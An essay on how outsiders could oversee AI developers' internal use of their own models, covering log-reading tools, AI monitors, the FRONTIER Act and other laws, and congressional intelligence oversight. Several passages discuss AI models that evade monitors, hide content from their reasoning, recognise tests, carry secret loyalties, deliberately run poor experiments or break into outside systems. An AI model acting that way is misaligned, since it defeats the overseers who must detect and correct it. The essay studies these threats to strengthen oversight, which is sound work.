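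In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 10 million would have cost roughly $5,000 at the same rate.

Discarding small groups is a serious drawback when reviewing internal use, because it can hide the person a reviewer may be looking for. If one executive is the only user asking for a particular kind of help, the summaries leave out those sessions. The summaries are useful for learning what a company does with its models and where to look next, but they cannot show that a particular person did nothing wrong.

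Outsiders have also used this system, now called Anthropic Insights. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each put their own questions to about 250,000 customer conversations. Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and their sizes. They could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its usage rules.

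Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended categories in each study before the researchers saw them, including descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. That is reasonable for a study of the public, but in a review of internal use, how someone got around the safeguards could be the most important finding. An outside reviewer would need to see it in confidence.

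To test the pilot's privacy protections, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from its results and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that layered protections like these can leak personal details. They consider such protections insufficient without the formal mathematical guarantees that some other systems offer.

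The answers can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. When asked what Claude did badly in each conversation, Claude will find something, however trivial, so Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Category titles tend to make minor problems sound worse, and two runs on the same conversations produce different categories. Anthropic therefore advises against using the categories to measure how common a harm is. It withheld one whole set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. The researchers had practised on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations, and nobody could check the originals.

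An auditor of an internal use log could avoid much of this trouble by combining private answers with a limited right to open sessions. Suppose the auditor asks, "Did the agent change a permission setting without a recorded approval?" and allows the answers yes, no and unclear. The AI reader returns only the totals. The auditor then opens 50 random sessions from each group, including the "no" group, to see whether the question worked, and rewords it if necessary. After this check, the auditor reads all the "yes" sessions. METR has done part of this, using AI agents to read transcripts in its own reviews. No human would read most employees' sessions, and the auditor would not have to trust the AI's answers without checking them.

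### The developer's own model as reader

Using the developer's best model to read the developer's log is convenient because the model is capable and already approved to handle the company's secrets. However, it may share the weaknesses of the models it is checking.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise run by AISI in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked the records of another, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it could also read the other model's full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the exact figures deserve caution. A plausible justification may have led GPT-6.2 Astra to accept a forbidden action. In other experiments, though, written reasoning has helped a monitor notice problems that the actions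 alone do not reveal.

AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Shared blind spots would reduce the benefit of adding a second reader. If two readers each miss 19% of violations independently, both will miss fewer than 4%, but if they miss the same ones, the second reader adds nothing. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare with others.

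The screening model could also be deliberately biased. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that secret loyalties could be very difficult to detect, especially if the developer's technology is far ahead of its overseers'. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive could screen everyone else's sessions perfectly and approve the chief executive's regardless. Staged misuses would expose this only if some appeared under senior people's accounts and the model did not realise they were tests. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* points out that models are getting better at recognising tests.

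An outside reviewer should search the logs with at least one model that the developer did not build. Using a competitor's commercial service would mean sending it the developer's research records, which no developer would willingly accept. A model with downloadable weights can instead run on isolated computers at the developer's premises. It may be less capable, but it can still be a useful check, and people should read the sessions on which the two models disagree.

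### Whether written reasoning will remain readable

Both human and AI readers currently get much of their information from the reasoning that models write as they work. In AISI's May 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues judged this reasoning the most informative source for monitoring. They considered records of actions a minimum, but not enough alone. These records are good evidence when the harm is obvious, as when an agent deletes a log. They are much less helpful when an agent deliberately runs a poor experiment, because an honest mistake would leave the same record.

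The May report identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were already weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives an example from AISI's mathematics tests. Without writing out any working, one recent model solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts.

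OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, but cautions that its two measures are imperfect. The experts AISI interviewed for the May report disagreed about whether future designs will reason entirely in internal states that people cannot read and, if so, whether watching actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm.

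AISI still finds monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Techniques that examine a model's internal workings directly might eventually compensate for it. Taylor and colleagues found that a few simple techniques were already in use, but that more advanced ones were not yet ready for broad safety-critical work.

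## What the law lets outsiders see

Laws give outsiders up to four levels of access to information about internal use. At the first level, the developer publishes its policy for managing risk. At the second, it regularly sends a regulator a summary of the risks it has found. At the third, a reviewer has the right to inspect the records behind the summary, including the log, without first suspecting a problem. At the fourth, an agency or an opponent in a lawsuit can compel the company to hand over records through a court order, but usually only once an investigation or dispute has begun.

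The United States has new AI laws at the two lower levels and much older powers of compulsion, but almost no right to inspect in between. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would create a right to inspect, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

| Law | What the developer provides | Who receives it | How often | Level of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk framework; summary of internal use risks | The public; a state office | Yearly review; every three months | Policy and summary |
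| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The public; a state office | Yearly review; every three months | Policy and summary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Report on each model, including its internal use | European AI Office | At release, then updates | Summary, with a power to compel |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Framework, summaries, and access to records | The public, officials and private reviewers | Summaries every three months; audit yearly; IVO report at least every six months | Policy, summary and inspection |
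| Federal Trade Commission Act | Documents and testimony | The commission | Case by case | Compulsion |
| Rules for civil lawsuits | Relevant records | The opposing side | Case by case | Compulsion |

### Policies and summaries in the states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Every three months it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing.

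California exempts these summaries from its public records law and restricts them to officials with a specific need to know. A developer can redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must keep the redacted text for five years, which would help an investigator who later gained the right to read it.

An honest summary can still be wrong. Any summary based on Anthropic's review systems would have left out the contractor exchanges that ran without biological-weapons filters, and an official who had only the summary could not have noticed the omission.

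The law's definitions also exclude some of the misuse that reviewers would most want to find. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed what would be a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A chief executive could build a secret loyalty into a model without causing such an incident for years. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee copied a frontier model's weights and no one was hurt, the developer would generally not have to report it under this rule.

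New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues, and requires the same quarterly summaries. Its duties begin in January 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours and register with the state. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that registration helps the state identify the developers the act covers but does not reveal which models they use internally.

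Illinois lawmakers passed their own frontier AI law, Senate Bill 315, in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a measure to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors treat the Illinois law as closely related to the California and New York laws, and their bill as introduced was meant to displace all three.

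### The EU's questions about internal use

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the code's Measure 7.1, signatories must tell the European AI Office, which supervises these models, how they have used a model and expect to use it. Charnock and colleagues quote the most relevant part, which covers "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This is better than California's approach in one respect, because companies must report what they do with the model as well as how dangerous they think it is.

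However, Kwon and Casper explain that developers don't have to submit the detailed report until they put a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office relies mainly on the developer's general safety framework. A developer might never have to submit a detailed report on a model like the one Anthropic staff were using heavily in August 2026, which had no planned release.

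It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers such a model. Kwon and Casper think it probably does, because the act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use" and exempts only those built and used solely for scientific research. Delaney and colleagues are more cautious because the act does not explicitly mention internal use. An AI system that both writes a company's production code and runs its experiments would be a difficult case under either reading.

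The European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and can evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers for refusing, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than any in the California law, but officials still have to know what to ask for.

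### How internal use escapes the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the state laws and the EU's rules with a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found that internal use could escape oversight under all of them. One reason is vague wording. California and New York expect developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so a developer could give 200 engineers a new model for a month and call it a trial. The 2025 bill would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they could enforce its rules only after the company had released the system.

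Newer bills have similar gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system but, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

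The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency access to powerful models for a 30-day review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that this review would come before a model's first release or its deployment after a substantial change. The review could catch a dangerous model before its public launch, but the developer's staff may have been using the model for months by then.

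Internal models also change faster than the reports about them. Customers expect fixed versions of a model, but developers can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time. California and New York do not specify which changes require a new summary before the next quarter. If a developer removed a safeguard the day after filing, the state might not learn of it for three months.

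The hardest problem is circular, as Kwon and Casper observe, because regulators need information about internal use to know when to demand information about it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it arrives. Those inspectors do not have to wait for the operator to decide that something is worth reporting. However, they also know roughly what a reactor should be doing, which is much harder to know about an AI research agent.

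### What a useful summary would contain

California and New York leave the content of the quarterly summaries largely to the developer. Two groups have proposed what to put in them.

Charnock and colleagues list questions about a model's capabilities, how staff use it, what safeguards apply and who governs its use. An outsider could later check the answers to some of these questions, such as what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, which uses the company prohibits, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors. If a developer reported that experts reviewed 95% of changes, an inspector could compare that figure with the approvals in the log.

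Delaney and colleagues organise their list around the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, and apply it to both the AI and people inside the company.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting on its own | Tests of its research and software skills | Whether it misbehaves when testers tempt it; incidents in real use | Its permissions, and how well the company monitors it |
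| Employee or contractor | How much more help the model gives than public models do | Staff vetting; records of security violations | Number of people at each level of access; logging |

One proposal would require a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would solve much of the timing problem, although the company would still decide what counts as substantial.

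Neither list gives outsiders the records themselves. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish brief summaries and show sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. They acknowledge that a developer may still worry that regulators will find its practices alarming, but argue that it benefits from discovering problems early. That is probably true when the problem is a faulty monitor. The argument is less persuasive when senior managers knowingly allowed the problem, because the people approving the report would then have a reason to keep it vague.

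### The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would move from summaries to inspection. Its main duties would apply to "large" developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have further duties.

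**Quarterly summaries.** Section 4(g) requires large developers to send a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers could propose another schedule but, unlike in California, would need the official's agreement. The bill also treats any unauthorised access to model weights as a reportable incident, whether or not it injures anyone.

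Under section 4(c), a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor gets timely access to all reasonably necessary records, staff and systems. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily, so the audit's value would depend largely on the minimum requirements the Under Secretary sets.

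**Limits on copying.** The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. An auditor who could neither keep notes nor run search software there would have to rely largely on the developer's searches. The bill does not directly address whether the developer must allow such software.

The audit must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how the developer designates and empowers the senior people responsible for its framework. This could let an outsider examine how much authority comes with a senior job title. However, the bill does not define "empowerment", so one auditor might accept an organisation chart while another might ask whether the officer had ever been able to stop a project.

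**Access for IVOs.** Section 5 requires each very large developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the safeguards are good enough, including for internal use, whereas the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own rules. The IVO can request unredacted records at any time. Security restrictions on the IVO must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. It would make sense to give the auditor the same protection against excessive restrictions, which it currently lacks.

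An IVO sets its own reporting schedule but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal opportunity to soften the findings before officials read them. If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

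The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can obtain the unredacted IVO report and its supporting materials, which could include extracts from the log. The developer publishes a redacted version, from which it may remove trade secrets and, more worryingly, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase broad enough to cover an account of how its monitoring failed. Officials can challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether it is justified.

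The rules for the annual audit are less clear. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. Congress should probably clarify which it intends.

**Lawful federal activity.** Section 2 excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, as California's law also does. This prevents a private assessor from ruling on a lawful military operation, for example, but it also makes it harder to catch officials misusing a developer's AI to seize power. The exclusion covers only lawful activity, but an IVO would often be unable to tell whether a secret government project was lawful, and the officials running it would presumably insist that it was. Even an illegal project might fall outside the definition,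 because the bill requires the same scale of death or damage as California's law.

This worry is greater because the reports go to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General, who both belong to the executive branch. Congress would get only reports on emergency orders and the market for IVOs, and an annual summary of incidents with the details removed. State attorneys general can choose to receive many of the reports, including those from IVOs. They are a useful check because voters elect most of them separately from the president, but they are not a substitute for a legislature.

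**Enforcement.** A developer that refuses access would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. For one continuing violation, that is at most $365 million a year, which the richest developers might be willing to pay, so the Attorney General's power to seek a court order is important. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

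The bill's largest omission is that it sets no general duty to log internal use or to retain those logs. Developers and IVOs must keep only IVO reports and their supporting materials, for at least five years. Even an IVO with excellent access could find that the company had deleted the logs for the relevant month. The Under Secretary could perhaps close this gap through the minimum requirements for frameworks, but putting logging and retention duties in the statute would be safer.

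### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and also to its Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December.

The November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, which is one of the most consequential forms of internal use.

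The rewrite would also change how the bill treats state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Under an outline Trahan released on 19 November, stricter state laws would stay in force and the bill would override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted at the end of November that the full text was not yet public. Any bill Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

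For now, most outside inspection depends on the developers' consent. The heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), so it gives auditors no legal right to records a company wants to withhold.

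### Demands from agencies and courts

Existing law can compel companies to disclose records that no AI statute covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand documents, written answers and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

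The FTC could seek a company's internal use log when investigating whether its public statements are deceptive. If a developer tells customers that it monitors all staff use of its models, and the log shows that it exempts senior managers, the statement may be deceptive. A published policy does little by itself, but investigators can test its claims. The FTC would have a harder time investigating an executive's private use of an unreleased model, because that use may have no obvious connection to consumers.

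A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Courts usually do so if the investigation is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the records are relevant. This test goes back to *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The agency does not have to prove wrongdoing first. Congress can also issue subpoenas.

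Private lawsuits can also reach logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The order covered most consumer chats and stopped applying to new ones that September.

The newspapers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

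This is a helpful precedent for outside reviewers because it kept OpenAI from choosing which parts of the sample its opponents would read. It also shows that a court can handle a very large set of logs without making them public. But the logs were customer conversations relevant to a specific copyright claim. Someone who only suspects misuse inside a developer would usually have no lawsuit to bring.

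Forcing a company to hand over records through the courts is also slow. Almost two years passed between the Times's complaint and the order to produce the sample. US law requires a company to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but this duty does not help with misuse that nobody outside the company has noticed.

### How a developer can resist

A developer's obvious defence against disclosure is trade secrecy, but US courts rarely treat it as an absolute reason to withhold evidence. A judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may read the records and what they may do with them. For an internal use log, the order might allow an outside expert, but not a competitor's employees, to see experimental results. The FRONTIER Act similarly gives reviewers more information than it gives the public.

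In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company's employees and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If an automatic log records that an agent copied a file at 3:14, an engineer's later sending it to a lawyer is therefore unlikely to make the log privileged, though the lawyer's analysis of the incident may well be.

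A developer might put lawyers in charge of every serious investigation to keep the findings confidential, but this does not always work. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing the bank, even though lawyers had directed the firm's work. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

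Privilege could still limit what auditors see, because a company that shows them a lawyer's memo may lose the right to withhold it from opponents in court. The FRONTIER Act's access clauses do not address this risk. Congress lets banks give privileged documents to federal examiners without waiving privilege against anyone else. Extending that rule to AI auditors and IVOs would remove a reasonable excuse for withholding the most informative accounts of an incident.

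Privacy is a stronger objection when a log contains customers' data or employees' personal conversations. In the Times case, the court relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order. That approach would work less well for internal use logs, because a reviewer often needs to know who ran the model. One solution is to replace names with consistent codes, so the reviewer can still follow one account across many sessions, and to reveal a person's identity only when the records justify further investigation.

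A developer may also insist that a judge review a demand before it lets officials in. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. A hotel keeper who refused could face arrest on the spot, up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Supreme Court struck the rule down, five to four, under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The city could require hotels to keep registers, but it could not punish them for refusing a demand until they had a chance to contest it before a neutral decision-maker.

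The court recognised an exception for closely regulated industries, but said it had placed only four in that category: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. A government could argue that frontier AI belongs with them because of its dangers, but it would be unwise to design an inspection law that depends on winning that argument.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids the problem by having developers hire private reviewers. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a court might not treat an IVO's visit as a government search. But the government would license the IVO and could order its assessments, and officials could demand the records it collected. The bill should therefore let a developer challenge a request quickly, without daily fines accumulating while the challenge is pending.

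A hearing gives the company time to alter the evidence. In *Patel*, the court suggested that police who feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing. An AI law could require the developer to preserve the disputed part of the log and immediately file the log's latest fingerprint with the court. The judge could then check whether anyone had changed the entries while the developer was contesting who may read them.

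## Oversight by legislatures

Legislatures have examined secret government work for decades, mostly at intelligence agencies. This experience is a useful guide to how they might handle an AI developer's internal use log, because in both cases outsiders rarely know what the records contain, and the organisation under review understands them better than its inspectors do.

### The tools

The US House and Senate each have an intelligence committee. Members can read classified material because of their office, but their staff need security clearances. The R Street Institute's *Spooks on the Hill* reports that members read this material in secure rooms and hold most hearings in private, and that the committees rely heavily on former intelligence officers. Former insiders know which questions to ask, though they may sympathise with old colleagues. A committee that reviewed AI developers would probably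 have to recruit from the developers and accept the same trade-off.

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents, if its inquiry could inform legislation. Congress does not consider itself bound by attorney-client privilege, so it may demand a lawyer's memo that a court would protect. Anyone who refuses risks prosecution for contempt. However, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a company on good terms with the president may face little risk of prosecution.

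Congress also controls agencies' budgets, but the division of work between its committees limits this power. The intelligence committees recommend spending, while separate appropriations committees provide the money. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Amy Zegart describes a spy satellite programme whose cost reportedly rose from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, although the satellite could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice, with bipartisan support, to cancel the programme, but the appropriations committees overruled the decision.

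The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Zegart reported in 2011 that intelligence agencies and the Justice Department had kept GAO from auditing the CIA for more than forty years. About 1,000 GAO employees held top secret clearances, but only 73 could see the most sensitive intelligence. A 2010 law let the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the agencies GAO would audit, decide what role GAO should have.

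The president must tell the intelligence committees about covert actions, which are operations meant to influence events abroad without revealing the US role.

### Patrols, alarms and elections

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways to use such tools. In a "police patrol", legislators regularly examine a sample of an agency's work, whether or not anyone has complained. With "fire alarms", they set up rules that help citizens and interest groups notice and report violations, and they respond to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because other people do most of the watching and the legislator who responds wins the gratitude of someone with a grievance. Even so, Congress also does a great deal of routine oversight that no complaint prompted.

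An alarm works only if someone outside knows about the problem and is free to speak. Farmers know when they lose a subsidy, but people probably don't know when an intelligence agency has copied their telegrams. Secret work therefore needs more patrols than ordinary government work does.

In *Eyes on Spies*, Zegart blames weak oversight of intelligence more on Congress than on the agencies' secrecy, because the work does little to help members get re-elected. Few interest groups follow it, and members cannot tell voters what they have done. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in office around 2009 had ever worked for an intelligence agency. House rules limited members to four terms on the Intelligence Committee, and the Senate had a similar limit until 2005. Bob Graham, a former chairman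 of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took half of a member's eight years. One staff member estimated that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material.

Zegart acknowledges that hearing counts are a crude measure. They leave out phone calls and staff visits, as well as any bad ideas an agency drops because it fears a hearing. Her evidence on expertise is stronger, and it supports her most useful point for AI, that even complete openness by the agencies would do little to improve oversight if legislators did not know what to ask.

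Legislators may have better electoral incentives to oversee AI. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But voters worried about jobs or electricity bills may not reward a legislator for reviewing access records.

### The Church Committee

Before the mid-1970s, Congress oversaw the CIA through a few senior members. The briefings they received were oral and often cursory, according to descriptions cited by the Congressional Research Service (2019). In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists in the United States for years, in violation of its charter. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate.

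Democrat Frank Church chaired the committee of six Democrats and five Republicans, and Republican John Tower was vice-chairman. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents over 16 months, with up to 150 staff. Church and Tower got President Gerald Ford to promise cooperation. Documents sometimes arrived late, but the staff saw material that the agencies had never shown to outsiders.

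Some of the most useful documents came from the agencies themselves. The CIA had already compiled an internal report on its misdeeds, known as the "Family Jewels", which investigators used to decide where to look. An AI developer's safety officer could help outside reviewers in the same way by keeping a list of incidents and exemptions.

The committee discovered programmes that the public had never heard of. In one, SHAMROCK, telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency copies of international telegrams for about thirty years. The committee also documented the FBI's long campaign to disrupt civil rights and anti-war groups, whose targets included Martin Luther King Jr. The inquiry began with a press report, an alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, but much of what it found came from the kind of searching that a patrol does. Investigators found SHAMROCK by reading files, and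 nobody outside could have complained about it because the people affected did not know it existed.

Critics accused Church of using the inquiry to run for president, and he did declare his candidacy in March 1976. Others said that congressional inquiries damaged the agencies. Church's committee held most of its hearings in private and selected a few cases for public hearings. The House ran its own investigation, which had more trouble keeping information secret. In January 1976 the House voted not to publish the investigation's report without the president's clearance, but someone leaked it to the journalist Daniel Schorr, and a New York newspaper printed much of it.

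The Church Committee made 96 recommendations. The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires the government to get warrants from a special court for some kinds of surveillance.

### Notice to eight leaders

In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran and told the intelligence committees only afterwards, because he feared a leak. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested future presidents could at least tell a smaller group. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains the rule that Congress then adopted. A president must normally report a covert action to both committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may instead tell only the "Gang of Eight",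 which consists of the two party leaders in each house and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee.

These leaders cannot veto the operation, but they can object and, over time, try to persuade Congress to cut off its funding. Critics say the leaders cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with colleagues on the committee, which makes it hard to check a technical claim or even remember it accurately.

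A legal duty to notify legislators does not guarantee that they will be told. In January 1986, President Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Congress found out that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed the sales.

Congress tightened the rule in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for restricting notice and, within 180 days, either inform all members of both committees or explain to them why the restriction is still necessary. This is a sensible compromise because it keeps secrecy that was justified at the start of an operation from becoming permanent by default.

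### The Senate study of CIA detention

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and used brutal interrogation methods on some of them. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the agency had told only the committee's chairman and vice-chairman about the programme until the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged it in September 2006. Officials disagreed about whether the rules for covert action applied. The Federation of American Scientists noted that Dennis Blair, nominated as Director of National Intelligence, said the programme was not a covert action, so notice should never have been restricted to a few leaders. A former CIA director gave a conflicting account.

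The committee began to investigate in December 2007, after news that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. In March 2009 it started a full study, which covered more than 6 million pages of CIA records.

The CIA would not send the records to the Senate. According to a March 2014 speech by Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, Senate staff instead worked in a CIA building in Virginia, on a computer network that the agency had set up for them and agreed to enter only for technical support. CIA contractors read every document before releasing it. The documents arrived without an index, so the staff asked for a search tool. In 2010 they noticed that some documents were missing. CIA personnel had removed about 920 documents or pages without telling them. If the Senate had kept a digital fingerprint of each document as it arrived, a routine check would have exposed the removals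 without relying on anyone's memory.

Staff also found an internal CIA review that, according to Feinstein, supported some of the study's harshest conclusions. They took a printed copy to the Senate. The agency suspected they had obtained it improperly and searched their part of the network in January 2014. It also asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting Senate staff. That July the CIA's inspector general concluded that five agency employees had improperly entered the committee's files or caused others to, and that the accusation against the staff rested on inaccurate information. CIA director John Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a review board Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline.

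Reviewers who work on an AI developer's premises would face the same problem. They need their own computers, or at least a record, kept by someone outside the company, of every access to their files. They also need good software, because the Senate study took more than three years to cover 6 million pages, and a large developer's log would be far longer.

The committee approved its study in December 2012 by nine votes to six and voted 11 to 3 in April 2014 to seek publication of parts of it, as Human Rights First recounts. On 9 December 2014 it released a summary of about 500 pages. Feinstein (2014), in *Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, told the Senate that the full report ran to 6,700 pages. That text is still classified. According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), the report's main conclusions were that the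 CIA had misrepresented its methods, overstated their results, and given inaccurate information to Congress, the Justice Department and its own inspector general, who had reviewed the programme himself.

Records written at the time revealed this after years of briefings had not, which is the best argument in either case for reading the log itself. The study's staff did not interview the CIA officers involved, partly because a criminal investigation was under way, and this left a serious gap. Most Republicans on the committee had withdrawn from the study in 2009, and both they and the CIA published reports disputing it. A legislature's findings can also lose their protection at the next election. After Republicans won the Senate, the new chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch in January 2015 to return its copies of the full report.

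### The British committee

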